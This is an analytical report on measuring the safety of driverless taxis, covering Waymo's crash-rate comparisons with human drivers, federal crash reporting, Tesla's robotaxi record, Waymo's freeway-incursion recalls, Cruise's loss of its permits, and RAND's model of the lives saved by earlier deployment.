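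By the end of stage 4, the cars will have driven 3.2 million miles in the city, still short of the 3.9 million that the zero-event rule requires to show an injury rate no higher than human drivers'. As the service grows to tens of millions of miles, a rule that allows no mishaps will eventually stop even a good fleet, so the company will have to judge its cars by comparing their crash rate with the human benchmark.

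## Comparing the record with human drivers after launch

Once a driverless service has driven tens of millions of miles, analysts can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on comparable roads (the human benchmark). Each rate is crashes divided by miles, so the result depends heavily on which crashes and miles the analyst counts.

### Building the benchmark

The most detailed public comparison comes from Waymo. The company calculates a human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of total driving in the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road the comparison covers, which exclude freeways. It then weights the rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile.

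The comparison depends heavily on location. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's San Francisco rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in that city, but only 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix.

The comparison also has to count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless companies report scrapes that most people wouldn't report to the police. Waymo cites federal estimates that police don't hear about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Its main comparison therefore leaves out minor contacts and uses three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. For serious injuries and deaths, Waymo obtains police reports on its own crashes, so police judge the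 severity for both groups.

If police miss 32% of injury crashes, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for the other two outcomes. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the overall conclusion does not depend on it.

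A company's record counts its own crashed cars, so the right human benchmark is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Using the crash rate would make a fleet that matched the national average look almost 80% worse than human drivers.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't have to judge its own blame, and the count includes the harm if other drivers keep hitting Waymo cars that brake unexpectedly. But a Waymo car that someone hits at a red light counts the same as one that ran the light. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or made no contact, because police records don't count such vehicles either. If a Waymo car made two other drivers collide without touching either, the comparison would leave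 out that crash.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies about 58 expected crashes (55 / 0.9482) and 3 observed.

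| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's table of rates is consistent with this. It lists 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.01 for Waymo, or about 57 and 2.7 crashes over 271.3 million miles. The city figures are also consistent. Phoenix's 89.50% reduction corresponds to one crash where 9.5 were expected, and San Francisco's 93.86% reduction corresponds to two where 32.6 were expected. The other three areas had no serious-injury crashes.

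The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution and treat the benchmark as exact. Three observed crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Dividing those limits by 58 gives a reduction of 85% to 99%.

The count of three may be slightly too low because it may omit some recent crashes. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't get a police report before it publishes. Three missing crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

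The airbag result is a useful check on the injury result because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Both results show an 82% reduction.

Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. So far, the record shows no sign that Waymo protects its passengers at the expense of people outside the car, one of Philip Koopman's concerns about net totals.

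Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, with 88 against 169 expected, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front. If drivers are running into Waymo cars that brake without an obvious reason, changes to the software could prevent some of these injuries.

### What these miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate used earlier, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. At least two fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymo cars by the end of 2025:

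- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into several vehicles stopped at an intersection, including an empty Waymo car. A person in another vehicle died.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car. Another driver then hit the motorcyclist, who died, and left the scene.

The Waymo car does not appear to have caused either crash. Both fit the category of serious injury or death, so they are probably two of the three crashes in the table.

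Two fatal crashes are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 over the same distance. Compared with the figure of three for human drivers, that ranges from 92% fewer to more than twice as many. The human figure is also rough, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and covers all American roads.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the software would reduce deaths, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

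### Outside checks and criticisms

Waymo's method passed peer review in 2025, when the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covering 56.7 million rider-only miles. The study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. The newer data cover almost five times the distance and show the same reduction at intersections.

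The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of police records. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicle technology explains little of the difference. EVwire reports that a later Swiss Re study found similar reductions in liability claims as Waymo entered new cities.

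It is still fair to criticize the evidence because Waymo or its partners produced much of it. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation for this reason. In Waymo (2026), the company's previous safety update, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions, but her informed opinion is not an audit. Waymo publishes its mileage, its benchmark data and the federal report number of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They still have to trust Waymo's mileage and its account of minor injuries. An auditor could check both against trip logs and claims.

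Quartz also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no driving in snow. It also doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so it understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do more late-night driving than average, and overstates it if they do less.

The human average is also a lenient benchmark, since it includes drunk and distracted drivers. But Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than that average. If attentive, sober drivers crashed at half the average rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. These objections could shrink the benefit considerably, but they are unlikely to reverse it on city streets like those Waymo uses.

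### Federal crash reporting

The crash reports behind most of these comparisons come from a federal order that NHTSA issued in 2021. Its third amendment took effect in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order applies to 106 named companies. They must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets these conditions:

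| Deadline | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except tow-aways |
| Middle of the following month | Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something | No report |

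Under the monthly rule, a company must report a scrape that causes $500 of damage if its robotaxi hit the other car, but not if the other car hit the robotaxi. This helps NHTSA focus on possible defects. However, no human crash record uses the same rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing property-damage crashes with human driving.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system and says it is not meant to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. Companies don't have to report mileage, fleet size or near misses. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order in its current form, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. When NHTSA amended the programme, Consumer Reports welcomed its survival but objected to the new exemptions and said the agency had done too little about underreporting.

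Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to withhold three pieces of information: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash.

Raw counts can also make companies with better data look worse. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will report crashes that a competitor never hears about. This is mainly a problem for driver assistance, because customers own most of the cars that use it.

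### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes until May 2026, when it released all 17, according to Electrek. All 17 happened with a safety monitor in the car. Small numbers and uncertain mileage now limit conclusions about the driverless service more than redaction does.

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through September 2026, in nearly 2 million miles since Tesla began removing safety monitors in January. Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues that the record is therefore getting worse, but mileage seems to have risen faster than crashes. Motorhead's mileage total and Tesla's totals of 380,000 miles in late July and one million in early September imply roughly 24 crashes per million miles up to late July, 15 in August and 6 in September. The dates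 don't line up exactly, and late reports could add to September's count, but these figures suggest an improvement.

None of these rates has a matching human benchmark, because they include minor contacts. The comparison can depend heavily on which benchmark is used. In February, Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 Tesla robotaxi miles. Tesla says its average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 over that distance. Fortune also cites a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over the same distance. The robotaxis therefore appeared to crash about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's benchmark and nine times as often by the federal one. Both figures probably exaggerate the difference, since people don't report many of the small collisions that robotaxi companies must.

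Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison, but Motorhead mentions only one in Tesla's driverless cars, which sent someone to hospital. One injury crash in 2 million miles is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. In Austin, where Tesla's service began, Waymo's rate is 0.52, and the human benchmark for Waymo's routes is 3.25. Tesla's cars could therefore be as safe as Waymo's or have five times its injury-crash rate. The upper limit is below the human benchmark, but a second injury crash would have raised it above the benchmark, to 3.6.

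Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since January 2026. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. Electrek (2026) describes one in which the remote driver steered up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include no such case. These crashes provide little evidence about how well Tesla's software drives, but they belong in the service's safety record because a remote driver's mistakes can also hurt passengers and bystanders.

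#### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

By mid-November, federal records listed eight Cybercab crashes. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, says four involved driverless cars in Austin and four versions with manual controls and a human supervisor. Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes a crash in Austin at 5 mph that led to hospital treatment, but Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that all the driverless crashes happened at about 5 mph or less, and that both injury crashes happened at higher speed with a test driver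 aboard. Tesla has not published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate.

#### Other operators

Without matching mileage, Zoox's crash reports also can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go cars averaged one airbag deployment per roughly 10 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 per million miles if only airbags in its own cars count and 0.29 if airbags in any vehicle count. Apollo Go's rate could therefore be higher or lower than Waymo's depending on which definition Baidu used, even before allowing for differences between Chinese and American traffic.

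### Harms that crash counts miss

In early March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today. A delay like this can be fatal, but it rarely appears in the federal data because the car doesn't hit anything. In July the head of NHTSA said driverless car companies must quickly fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Department of Transportation's warning that a car unable to deal safely with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public".

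Dangerous driving can also go unrecorded until someone gets hurt. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis allegedly speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner's evidence is three links to video. The allegation is unproven, but regulators could check it against speed logs long before any effect appeared in the crash rate.

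Human drivers also block ambulances and speed past schools, so a fair comparison would need a human benchmark for these harms too. Speed cameras could provide one for school zones. For ambulances, dispatchers already record when crews set off and arrive, and crews could note which vehicles delayed them and for how long.

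## Responding to incidents: pauses, restrictions and recalls

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times. None of these incidents caused a collision, so they don't appear in the company's crash counts, but they led to two recalls and a ban from California's freeways. An operator has to respond to this kind of failure before it hurts anyone. It will probably respond better if it makes the main decisions about how to do so before launch, when it doesn't yet have an incident to explain or a service to protect.

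### What to decide before launch

| Step | Decisions to make before launch |
|---|---|
| Detect | Which events staff will search for, in which data, and how complaints from riders, police and road crews will reach safety staff |
| Judge severity and recurrence | How to rate the harm an event could plausibly have caused, and how many similar events count as a pattern |
| Restrict or stop | Which operating conditions to drop for each kind of failure, who can order this at any hour, and how fast every car must comply |
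| Disclose | Whom to tell, by when, and which recordings and logs to hand over |
| Fix | Which temporary measures are acceptable, and who decides that engineers have found the cause |
| Verify | How much testing and driving without a recurrence the fix needs, and what result counts as failure |
| Resume | Who approves the return, how many cars go first, and what would take them off the road again |

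Incidents are hard to detect because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone won't log that it entered one. Staff need an independent check, such as comparing the routes cars have driven with road agencies' lists of planned closures. Outsiders' reports also matter, and NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses after a media report of a single incident. Riders' complaints should go to safety staff as well as customer service. One rider whose car drove into a freeway construction zone expected to die, and Waymo offered three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

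Staff should judge an event by the harm it could have caused, because a harmless outcome may be luck. None of the 24 freeway incursions ended in a collision, but even if the incursions were independent, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of such incursions end in one.

When the cause of an incident is unknown, the first restriction should be wide enough to cover it, whatever it turns out to be. If cars enter closed lanes at one interchange, the company should stop driving on all freeways and resume on some of them once engineers know what went wrong. Losing some rides to an overly wide restriction is less harmful than leaving road workers exposed with one that is too narrow.

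### Waymo's freeway incursions in 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the fix is a remote software update. Waymo gave its account of the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the counts for the autumn incidents, taken from a later federal filing.

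| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
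| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
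| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The DMV's account includes three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Kelety reports that the DMV dates this to 5 November, so it appears separate from the three-car incident on 9 November.

Waymo tried to fix the problem three times. In April, it improved how its service tracked planned closures and responded to them. The May failure was different because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update therefore changed how the cars drove. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority and slowed any car that detected it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

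The filings list no incursions between 25 June and 1 October, a gap of 14 weeks. In the spring, Waymo had incursions on three days in less than six weeks, so a gap that long is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Either the June update helped or the cars drove fewer freeway miles. A manager reviewing the fix in September would have had good reason to think it had worked. More freeway driving, a later software version or busier roadworks could each explain why the incursions came back.

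The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes.

#### The ban and the national pause

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The agency said in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that this happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

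According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order restricts both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo uses the same software in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo chose to stop its driverless freeway service in those cities too, and had announced this by 17 November, when the ban became public. News reports called this the second freeway pause of the year, but Waymo told NHTSA that it had restricted freeway driving in April as well as May.

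Only one of the two November recalls had a fix when Waymo filed it. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's hand signals until something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. In a recall over flooded roads that May, it had similarly tightened weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure (NHTSA, 2026). Restricting operation is a good temporary measure because it takes effect at once and doesn't depend on finding the cause.

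#### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". That is a weak defence, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake. If seven Waymo cars pass between cones on the same day, one software weakness may be responsible for all seven errors, whereas seven human drivers would probably have made separate mistakes.

Waymo also pointed to its low overall injury-crash rate. That rate excludes freeways, but even one that included them could be low despite this failure. Suppose cars enter closed lanes once per million miles, and one in every 100 of those entries seriously injures a road worker. That would add 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about the same as Waymo's rate on city streets. The rate would double but still be about 90% below the human benchmark for those streets.

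Someone who judges Waymo only by its overall safety record could therefore accept the incursions. They would be unacceptable under Philip Koopman's conditions, because they are an unresolved defect and raise the risk to one identifiable group. Even someone who cares only about the overall record has a strong reason to insist on a fix, since Waymo can stay off freeways in the meantime and keep nearly all the benefit of its city driving.

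### How much evidence a fix needs

Waymo began returning its cars to freeways nine days after it started installing the June update. Suppose the old software had entered a closed lane once per million freeway miles. By the zero-event rule, Waymo would need about 3 million freeway miles without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that the new software was no worse, and 30 million to show that it was at least ten times better. If the fleet drove a fifth of its 560,000 daily miles on freeways, it would take about four weeks to cover 3 million miles and nine months to cover 30 million.

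A fix that works can fail a strict test. The table compares an ineffective fix, which leaves the incident rate at one per million miles, with one that cuts it to one per ten million.

| Test | Chance that a useless fix passes | Chance that a tenfold cut passes |
|---|---|---|
| No incursions in 1 million miles | 37% | 90% |
| No incursions in 3 million miles | 5% | 74% |
| At most one in 4.7 million miles | 5% | 92% |
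| No incursions in 30 million miles | Almost none | 5% |

Software with a tenfold lower rate would average three incursions in 30 million miles, so it would almost always fail the last test. To have an 80% chance of passing, its incursion rate would have to be more than 130 times lower than before. A company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether a fix helps, but it needs much longer to learn how much. The 4.7-million-mile test is a sensible minimum, provided the company decides beforehand to allow one incursion.

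The old rate is uncertain too. If cars that entered closed lanes on the same day met the same closure, Waymo's 13 spring incursions amount to only three independent failures. With so few, the true average could be as low as 0.6 failures over the same distance. Waymo would then need almost five times as many miles without an incursion to show that the new software was no worse.

#### Counting closures instead of miles

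Most freeway miles contain no roadworks, so they provide no evidence about this fault. If a car meets a lane closure once per 10,000 miles, one incursion per million miles means one failure per 100 closures. About 300 closures without a failure would show that the new software is no worse than the old, and 3,000 would show a tenfold reduction in the failure rate.

Test cars with specialists at the wheel can seek out closures. Fifty cars that each pass six closures a night would make 300 passes in one night and 3,000 in ten. Engineers would have to count any takeover that prevented an incursion as a failure. The closures would also have to vary in layout, lighting and weather, because sending 50 cars past the same six closures provides much less evidence than sending them past 300 different ones.

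These tests can't replace monitoring after the cars return to service, since the next closure may be unlike any in the sample. The company should return only a few cars at first and keep counting incursions per closure. It should also repeat the tests after every update that affects how the cars recognise lanes or choose between hazards. If a later version caused the October incidents, testing only in June could not have caught the problem.

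#### When engineers can find the exact cause

Verification is much easier when the fault is in ordinary code. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai, a driverless car developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), attributes the crash to a tiny rounding discrepancy that could make a diagnostic check wrongly report a mismatch in the car's location data. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

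Engineers could recreate that discrepancy, correct the code and confirm that the check no longer misfired. NHTSA accepted the remedy for the three affected cars. Recognising a construction zone, however, depends on learned behaviour, which has no single faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can replay all 24 of Waymo's incursions and confirm that the new software avoids them, but that doesn't show how it would handle a different arrangement of cones.

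#### What outsiders could check

In the first version of its recall report, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and said it would update the filing once it had deployed a remedy (NHTSA). It filed the amended version on 2 July, a week after its cars had begun returning to freeways. That version describes what the software update changed but gives no test results. Waymo may have had strong evidence that the fix worked, but readers of the report could not assess that evidence.

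California now requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before they return to freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV would make this requirement much clearer by stating how many closures the cars must handle, how varied those closures must be and how many failures it will allow. It should publish these criteria before it sees the results.

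### Disclosure and the loss of Cruise's permits

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 in a dispute over disclosure. Earlier that year, in August, its cars blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke permits at the time, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. This halved the public's exposure to the cars but did not change how they drove.

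On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing the person into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car stopped after the impact, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it.

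The unseen part of the video mattered most for judging the software. Another driver had caused the first impact, but the software caused the dragging by moving the car afterward. An incomplete account of one crash also gives regulators reason to doubt the company's mileage, test results and explanations of earlier crashes.

An operator can reduce this risk by deciding before launch to hand over the whole recording, from well before the first impact until emergency crews have finished. It should also have someone outside the public relations team write down everything the car did wrong. Early accounts will contain mistakes, so staff need a deadline for correcting them.

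Waymo's much milder treatment in 2026 may have had causes other than candour. Its freeway incursions hurt nobody, and by then the DMV could restrict a road type without taking away the whole permit. That power also makes candour easier, because a company has less to fear from an honest report if it expects to lose freeway access for a few months rather than its whole business.

### School buses and another fix in doubt

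Waymo's cars have broken the law around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with its red lights flashing, but then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back, when a child may still be crossing. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, according to the recall notice *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), and filed the recall in December.

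A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. A fix for school buses should be easier to verify than one for freeway closures, because buses run on fixed routes every school day and districts with cameras on their buses can count violations without relying on Waymo's data.

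### Whether recalls and permit limits give the right incentives

Recalls cost Waymo little money, though they bring bad publicity. The company owns its cars, so it has no customers to notify or dealers to pay, and in June it updated the whole recalled fleet in two weeks. The low cost also gives Waymo less reason to argue that a fault isn't a defect. The June recall was its sixth, but ranking companies by their number of recalls would penalise those that report faults promptly.

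A manufacturer completes a recall by installing the remedy, whether or not the problem stops. This makes sense for a cracked bolt, because engineers can test the replacement before shipping it. Every car in Waymo's June recall had the new software by 29 June, but cars were entering closed lanes again in October. NHTSA can reopen the issue, as it did with the school buses, but a year is a long time to wait. For faults in learned software, the agency could keep the recall open until the company shows that its cars have handled a set number of lane closures or school bus stops without repeating the fault.

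A permit restriction gives a company a stronger incentive to verify a fix because the company loses income until it satisfies the regulator. Suppose one more month of testing would cost a month of freeway income, while a recurrence would bring a six-month ban. The extra month is worth it financially if it lowers the chance of a ban by more than about 17 percentage points. If the ban would last only two months, the testing would have to lower that chance by more than 50 percentage points. A regulator that lifts a restriction after another hasty fix therefore gives the company less reason to test the next fix properly.

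Recalls and restrictions can discourage companies from looking for their own faults. The California DMV used to learn about stranded driverless cars from social media and news reports, but the state's new rules require companies to report each stranded car, including how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

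If a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything or getting stuck, and no officer sees it, the incident may still not appear in these reports. California could address this by requiring companies to report every entry into a closed road. It could also impose longer restrictions when outsiders discover a pattern that the company failed to report, which would give companies more reason to look for faults themselves.

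## Whether deploying sooner saves lives, and who bears the risk

If driverless cars are safer than the people who would otherwise drive, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths. A regulator who orders a pause or another year of testing has to weigh the crashes this prevents against those human drivers cause in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published the best-known estimate of this trade-off in 2017.

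### The RAND model

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without autonomous cars. The user enters assumptions about how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become and how quickly autonomous cars spread. The other inputs are how much extra travel autonomous cars cause, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model calculates deaths from these assumptions but does not predict whether they will hold.

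RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing consumer sales of autonomous cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In the long run, waiting for 75% or 90% did not lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions the researchers tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short run, release at 10% saved more lives in nearly all conditions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), earlier release could save thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

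RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in detail. In one, sales begin in 2020 with autonomous cars that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of U.S. driving by 2060 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, sales begin in 2040 with nearly perfect cars, which spread faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

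In a rough calculation, early release saves about 1.9 times as many lives as late release, which matches RAND's ratio. The calculation assumes that the cars' safety and their share of driving both rise in a straight line, and that human drivers stay as dangerous as they are now. Only about 7% of the lives saved by early release come in the first 15 years, and the rest come later because the cars already do much of the driving by the time they are very safe.

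The argument for early release therefore depends less on the lives saved at the start than on the assumptions that wide use makes the cars improve faster and that people keep buying them. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, at the time. It said that neither the spouse nor Nuro had influenced the work, which went through peer review.

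### A worked example

Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths per decade when humans do all the driving. The number of lives autonomous cars save in a decade is 10,000 × their share of driving × the fraction by which they reduce deaths per mile. The table uses invented figures for the share and the reduction, and covers 30 years.

| Policy and assumption | First decade (share × safety gain) | Second decade | Third decade | Lives saved |
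|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the cars are 80% safer | None | 20% × 80% | 60% × 90% | 7,000 |
| Release when they are 10% safer | 10% × 10% | 40% × 60% | 80% × 90% | 9,700 |
| Early release, but the cars are really 20% more dangerous at first | 10% × −20% | 40% × 60% | 80% × 90% | 9,400 |
| Early release, but older cars cannot be upgraded | 10% × 10% | 40% × 30% | 80% × 60% | 6,100 |
| Early release, but a backlash bans the cars for the second decade | 10% × 10% | None | 20% × 80% | 1,700 |

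Under the original assumptions, early release saves 2,700 more lives than later release. Overestimating the cars' initial safety makes little difference, because there are few of them in the first decade. They would have to be 3.6 times as dangerous as human drivers throughout that decade to cancel the advantage of early release.

Slower improvement matters more, but only if it affects the early cars in particular. If all cars improve more slowly, the country that waits for 80% also has to wait longer. In the table, the problem is that many people still drive old cars that can't run the better software.

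The backlash does the most damage. If waiting carries no risk of a backlash, early release is the worse policy whenever its chance of provoking one is above about one in three. That chance also depends on how safe the cars are at launch, so an error that directly causes 300 deaths could cause thousands by provoking a ban. RAND quotes Kalra as saying that a major backlash could cause the greatest loss of life over time. For that reason, Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect.

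### Doubts about the assumptions

#### Nobody can measure a 10% improvement before launch

RAND concedes that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car has reached a given level of safety. Showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving by the formula Kalra and Paddock used in 2016. That is nearly 190 times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A 10% rule would therefore release cars based on someone's belief that they are 10% safer. If developers make that judgment, those who overestimate the safety of their own cars will tend to launch first.

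A taxi service that grows in stages can limit the harm from such a mistake much more easily than a carmaker that sells 200,000 cars in the first year.

#### Learning may not need mass deployment

RAND found that waiting could do about as well as early release if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but judged this implausible. Waymo's record makes it look much more plausible, because the company achieved its 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets while driving less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year.

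Waymo has been testing since 2009, and wider deployment might have produced the same result sooner. But Waymo ran its own small service with driverless cars on public roads instead of selling the cars to consumers, an approach that differs from both policies RAND compared. It learned much of what it would have learned from wider deployment while exposing the public to far less risk.

Waymo's results also strengthen the case for letting a proven service expand quickly, but they do little to support the early deployment of a newcomer whose cars are only 10% safer than human drivers. Each rider the newcomer took from a service that is 80% safer than human drivers would face more risk.

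#### People may travel more

In *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geary and Danks (2019) imagine 3 trillion miles of driving a year with 30,000 deaths. If autonomous cars cut deaths per mile by 10% but people drive 20% more, annual deaths rise to 32,400.

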